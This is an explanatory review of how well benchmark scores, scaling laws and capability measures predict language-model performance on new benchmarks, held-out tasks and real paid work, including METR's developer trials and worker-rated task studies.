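People are poor at predicting how well a model will perform. According to Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier work, Nicholas Carlini found that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. Other researchers found that people who had used a model tended to overestimate its future performance, especially when the model was large and the stakes were high.

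Automatic predictors did better in several earlier studies. In one, a small language model identified nearly half of a larger model's failures in advance, so the larger model didn't have to be run on those questions. In another, a predictor was more accurate than the models' own confidence at predicting results on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

PredictaBoard, a benchmark from Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a language model together with a method for predicting its successes. The score can favour a weaker model if its failures are easier to predict. Suppose model X completes 80 of 100 tasks, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Model Y completes only 70, but a predictor flags 40 tasks as likely failures, including 28 of the 30 that Y fails. A company that accepts a failure rate of at most 5% can't use X, but it can give Y the 60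 unflagged tasks and expect two failures.

### Observational scaling laws

Sometimes the question is how a larger model will score on a benchmark that only smaller ones have taken. Ordinary scaling laws predict this from the model's size or training compute. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, which they called observational scaling laws. As Kearns describes it, the method first summarises a model's known benchmark scores as a few capability numbers and then uses those to predict its score elsewhere:

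predicted score = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the capabilities, the βs weight each capability by how much it matters for the new benchmark, α is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Within a family of models, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the weights are the same for all families, so they can be estimated using models from every family.

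For example, suppose only one capability matters, its weight is 2 and α is −3. If a family's small and medium models have capabilities of 0.5 and 1.0, their predicted scores are 12% and 27%. If the medium model used ten times as much compute as the small one, a further tenfold increase should bring the capability to 1.5 and the predicted score to 50%.

Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which scores vary most, to extract the capabilities from 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation and the first three for 96.7%. They then fitted the equation to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would perform. These predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or size alone. The method even worked for some "emergent" abilities, where scores stay close to chance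 in small models and rise suddenly in larger ones.

Unlike demand ratings, this method can't predict results on a benchmark that no model has been tested on, because it needs some scores to estimate the weights. It also can't predict which individual questions a model will get right.

### Kearns's attempt to separate size from capability

Kearns retested the approach on a much larger set of models and proposed a replacement. Principal components do not separate errors specific to one benchmark from differences in capability. If a model can solve a benchmark's problems but mishandles its format, the low score lowers the model's estimated capabilities, and therefore its predicted scores on benchmarks with a different format.

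Factor models avoid this problem by giving each benchmark its own error term. But they leave out model size, even though, in Kearns's view, their largest factor mostly reflects it. In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each benchmark still has its own error term. If the capabilities contain less noise from particular benchmarks, they should transfer better to new benchmarks.

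The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Kearns dropped 181 models with missing results, which left 4,395 models with scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The questions were all multiple choice, so Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing. Kearns then converted them to a log-odds scale and used five capabilities in every model.

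The evidence that size explains the dominant general factor is weaker than Kearns suggests. In a plain factor model of the original scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, which used converted scores and included size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But a plain factor model of the converted scores, without size, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale, not the addition of size, removed the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two statistics that balance fit against complexity, but it made the fit itself slightly worse.

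Kearns tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time and estimating the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden subtask to estimate how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared errors on the log-odds scale.

| Basis of the prediction | Weakest 80% (used for fitting) | Strongest 20% (hidden) |
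|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Both sets of capabilities predicted results better than model size did on all 19 subtasks, and they cut the average error by more than half. This supports Ruan and colleagues' central idea that a model's scores on other benchmarks are a better predictor than its size.

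It is much less clear which of the two kinds of capability predicts better. The structured model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 subtasks and its average error was 22% lower, but Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, although both methods were tested on the same subtasks. Comparing Kearns's published errors subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. One subtask, about working out when someone could have visited a place, accounts for 70% of the improvement. Without it, the structured model's error is only 10% lower.

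The hidden subtasks share a source and a format with the others, and the method also learned from about 3,500 models' scores on each hidden subtask, so these subtasks were not truly unseen. Some of the strongest models probably shared a base model with models in the fitting data. Kearns also chose the number of capabilities using all 19 subtasks, including those later hidden, but this leak was smaller and affected both methods.

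Kearns compared how well plain factors and the structured model fitted the data, but not how well they predicted results, so it is unclear whether any gain in prediction came from including size or from giving each benchmark its own error term.

### Forecasts for later systems

Forecasting a future model's results is harder than predicting an existing model's hidden results, because developers may change how they train models in the meantime. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts against later releases, using six benchmarks and about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026.

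Zhang and colleagues define a "capability boundary" as the score that only a small share of models exceed for a given amount of pretraining compute. It describes roughly the best result that developers can expect from that much compute, not the limit of one system. They fitted the boundaries to earlier generations of models and checked them against later ones. If 95% of models should score below a boundary, for instance, and 93.5% of later models do, the coverage error is 1.5 percentage points. The error was under 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks.

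In mathematical reasoning, however, the boundary kept rising, as later models got more out of the same compute than earlier ones had suggested. Compute is therefore a poor basis for long-range forecasts where training methods are improving quickly. Even a boundary with accurate coverage predicts only how many models will fall below it, not where any particular model will be.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed curve to predict how a model's accuracy will change as training continues. The network is trained on the training histories of open models, and it bases its predictions on a model's accuracies so far and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were absent from its training. Since it uses a model's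 earlier accuracy on a task to predict later accuracy, it wouldn't help with a task the model had never attempted.

### Ability or resemblance to old tasks?

Accurate predictions don't prove that a measure reflects an ability. The predictions may be accurate because the new tasks resemble old ones. Also, the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* makes accurate forecasts without estimating any ability that a person could name.

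As a check, Zhou and colleagues removed the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability, which don't reflect a particular skill or kind of knowledge. The table gives the AUROC with and without them.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only those three | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The other 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

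The three ratings alone predict a good deal, so part of the apparent difference in ability could come from guessing, memorisation or long questions. But the 16 ratings for skills and knowledge predict almost as well without those three as with them, even on unseen benchmarks. The two groups overlap, since a long question often demands more reasoning, so the table can't show exactly how much each contributes to the predictions.

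The simple formula that subtracts each demand from the system's ability provides stronger evidence, because it has no trained component that could pick up the style of a benchmark. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, about the same as the random forest's 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. For o1, the formula scored 0.73 and the forest 0.71. The comparison favors the formula, because Zhou and colleagues had calculated the abilities from the same questions and chose the best of three versions afterwards. However, a profile has only 18 numbers, so it can't store the answers to 16,108 questions. The formula's probabilities were much less reliable, with a calibration error of 10.6 points compared with the forest's 3.7.

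Measured abilities therefore seem to account for much of the predictive success on unseen benchmarks, while resemblance to old questions inflates results on familiar ones. The embedding-based predictor's sharp drop in performance fits this explanation. Some of the success on unseen benchmarks may still come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones, which is less useful than distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. A more direct test would rewrite questions so that they look different but make the same demands. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a system may answer two phrasings of a question differently even though both would usually get the same ratings, and forecasts based on those ratings could not anticipate the difference.

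Systems can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, studied propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering without enough knowledge. More ability normally helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a very cautious system will wrongly take the first and a reckless one the last. Their model multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that the chance of success is highest when the propensity lies within a suitable range:

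chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets how steep the curves are, and A scales the peak to 100%. If the upper limit is infinite, the equation becomes an ordinary item response model, in which a higher θ is always better.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a propensity. They estimated each model's propensities on one benchmark, using easy questions so that ability wouldn't limit success. These estimates predicted the model's behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with capability estimates gave better predictions than using either alone. A system may therefore fail an unfamiliar task that is well within its measured abilities because it is too cautious or too willing to guess.

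## Do these measures predict results in real work?

Researchers usually test a measure's forecasts on held-out benchmark questions, which lack some of the difficulties of paid work. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to update the sales slides for Thursday's meeting. The assistant has to know which of three spreadsheets is current, guess that the finance director will want last year's figures too, ask a colleague for a missing number, and decide when the slides are good enough. To turn this request into a benchmark question, a designer would attach the right spreadsheet, specify the comparison, supply the missing number, and write a program to check the totals. The question would test arithmetic fairly but leave out most of what made the request difficult.

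When they introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks differ from real work (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). Automatic scoring tends to make the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgements. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, and limits on resources are loose.

Lack of access to information can also limit how much time a chatbot saves. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play workers going through their tasks step by step with a chatbot. Apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles to saving time were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot couldn't use. A higher benchmark score would remove neither obstacle, though these findings come from simulated work rather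 than observations of real work.

### The same code marked twice

METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about quality that no program can check, because researchers marked the same output in two ways. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 requested changes to two large open-source software projects without seeing the maintainers' tests. The maintainers had already made these changes themselves, taking between 20 minutes and four hours for each, with an average of 1.3 hours.

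For the automatic score, the researchers ran those tests on the agent's code. For the holistic score, they read one attempt per task and judged whether a maintainer could add it to the project without substantial further work. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points, but none of the 15 attempts they read was ready to use.

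| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the core function, faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. But only four attempts passed. Even if half of all passing attempts were ready to use, all four would fall short about 6% of the time.

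The passing code was still useful. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring it up to standard, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to make the changes themselves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what the horizon would predict. The forecast was roughly accurate in unfamiliar projects when software scored the work, but not when the researchers applied a maintainer's standard. These were mature projects with strict rules, and the agent used a basic harness, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The score of zero out of 15 also comes from an early 2025 model, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

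### What experienced workers would accept

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had people with experience of the job rate the models' answers. They took tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, keeping only those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The final data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models answered each example, and workers rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them.

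A rating of 7 meant the answer was just sufficient without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%.

The time a task takes people predicted these ratings only weakly. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In METR's original data, Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08, which would reduce 60% to about 34%.

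A time horizon is a misleading unit when the curve is this flat. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that improves by two points doubles its horizon. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models' horizons doubled every 2.7 months, while their failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it in 2.2 to 2.8 years. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. The flat curve also makes strict standards hard to meet. At 80% success, the feasible task length never exceeded about five minutes.

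It is unclear why the curve is so much flatter than METR's. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changes its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. The field of work can't fully explain the difference either, because the drop was only 0.29 for computing and mathematical jobs. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that METR's tasks have more clearly determined answers.

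The survey's format may also have made long tasks look easier than they are. Each example contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. The computing and mathematical tasks take people 20 hours on average, and a rater who reads a few hundred words may miss faults that would appear once someone used the answer. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could also have made long tasks look harder, by holding models back.

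The newest models in the survey date from 2025, so its success rates are out of date. The slope was almost the same for 2025 models as for earlier ones, which suggests that the weak link with task length may have changed less since then.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's own suite moved closer to real work in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added the task of designing new AI evaluations. None of the models' designs was useful to METR. But according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably be competent even if METR would not want to run it.

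Ratings like these show the direction of progress but not its speed, because nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the next one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The same contrast had appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. Given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated had completed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that finding to tasks with checkable results.

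*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), as described in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), reports how often agents succeed at work given to them by OpenAI's own staff. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. One overall score would hide this gap of more than 50 points, which matters to someone deciding what to delegate.

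*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checks forecasts based on general scores against internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons and compared them with the companies' figures for the same models. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The OpenAI ratio implies that the company's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

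Using an 80% success threshold probably makes the forecasts look worse than a 50% threshold would. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon must be around two hours, which is ten times their 80% horizon. In METR's original suite, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon. The agents' success rate at OpenAI therefore seems to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, as it did in the survey of workers, and a more gradual fall lowers the 80% horizon.

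Some requests from staff may also be impossible. If one in ten were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The exact ratio of 33 deserves little weight, since it also depends on converting one measure into another. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, so the forecasts seem to have been too high.

### Do general scores forecast paid work?

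Benchmarks of paid work are a stricter check than other academic tests. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The launch figure is therefore outdated as evidence that agents can do almost no freelance work.

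General scores rose over the same period, but that doesn't mean they could have forecast this result. A single score of 2.5% can't determine both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope in the ECI's equation. Suppose the best models' capability rose by 0.63 units over the next 13 months, about the pace since the first reasoning models. The forecast for November 2026 would then have depended on the assumed slope:

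| Assumed slope | Forecast score |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 8 | 80% |

The actual result fits a slope slightly above 5, which is plausible, but nobody could have known the slope at launch. The rise is much easier to explain with the ECI afterwards than it would have been to predict.

Strict marking adds to the difficulty. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests written by professionals in 13 fields, each with the complete workbook or data file it referred to. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, passing 38.3% of attempts, and the median score was 19.3%.

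Each request had about 11 criteria. A model that met 92% of them, with its misses spread at random, would pass only about 39% of attempts, so a model can score low even when most of its work is right. Accuracy on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole job will be right.

Wan and colleagues tested whether benchmarks written for particular occupations are better than general ones at predicting results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They had language models write and check 50 requests for each of 43 occupations that GDPval covers. A language model then judged each system's answers against those of a reference model. The study covered ten systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

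The correlation between the two sets of rankings averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though only seven of the nine were statistically significant. Because "at least as well" includes ties, this is modest support for tailoring benchmarks to the job. The new requests cost less than $1,000 in total, while Wan and colleagues roughly estimate that GDPval's cost at least $500,000.

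There is some reason to doubt the automated judge. Wan and colleagues built a related set of 143 benchmarks from real chatbot requests, and 37 had a clear winner. In 35 of those, the winner was gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge's scores may reflect that model's style of answer rather than its quality. All ten systems are now far behind the best, so the rankings themselves are of little use to a buyer.

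In Zhu's data, a simple average of scores on other benchmarks predicted scores on economic benchmarks well, but newer models tend to do better on both. General scores are therefore good evidence that this year's best model will do more paid work than last year's. They are much weaker evidence of what share of the work it will complete, or of which of two models released in the same month an employer should choose.

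### Time saved

An agent can complete many tasks without saving anyone time. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

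An agent that succeeds on 38% of tasks may not save a developer any time. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, instructing the agent takes 10 minutes, and checking its work takes 15. If the agent fails, the developer does the whole task by hand. The average time is then 25 + 0.62 × 60, or about 62 minutes. If the successful attempts also need 20 minutes of tidying, the average rises to about 70 minutes. With a success rate of 90% and no tidying, it falls to 31 minutes.

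The 18 tasks that METR graded twice came from two of the projects in this trial. The researchers think the agent's unfinished code helps explain why a model with a one-hour time horizon slowed people down on tasks of about that length. Experienced maintainers also work much faster on their own projects than the newcomers whose times METR uses, so the model had less time to save them.

In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up that suggested a speed-up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considered the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

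The tasks that developers withhold from the trial are probably the ones on which AI helps most. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall when all the tasks take equally long by hand. If the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving. The time spent on each task is also hard to record when a developer runs several agents on different tasks at once. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result about the tools of early 2025, but it should not be used as an estimate for current ones.

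A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

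Because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back the work that suits AI best. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI. It also covers only one task, whose result software can measure. The speed-up may be quite different on work that needs an expert's judgement.
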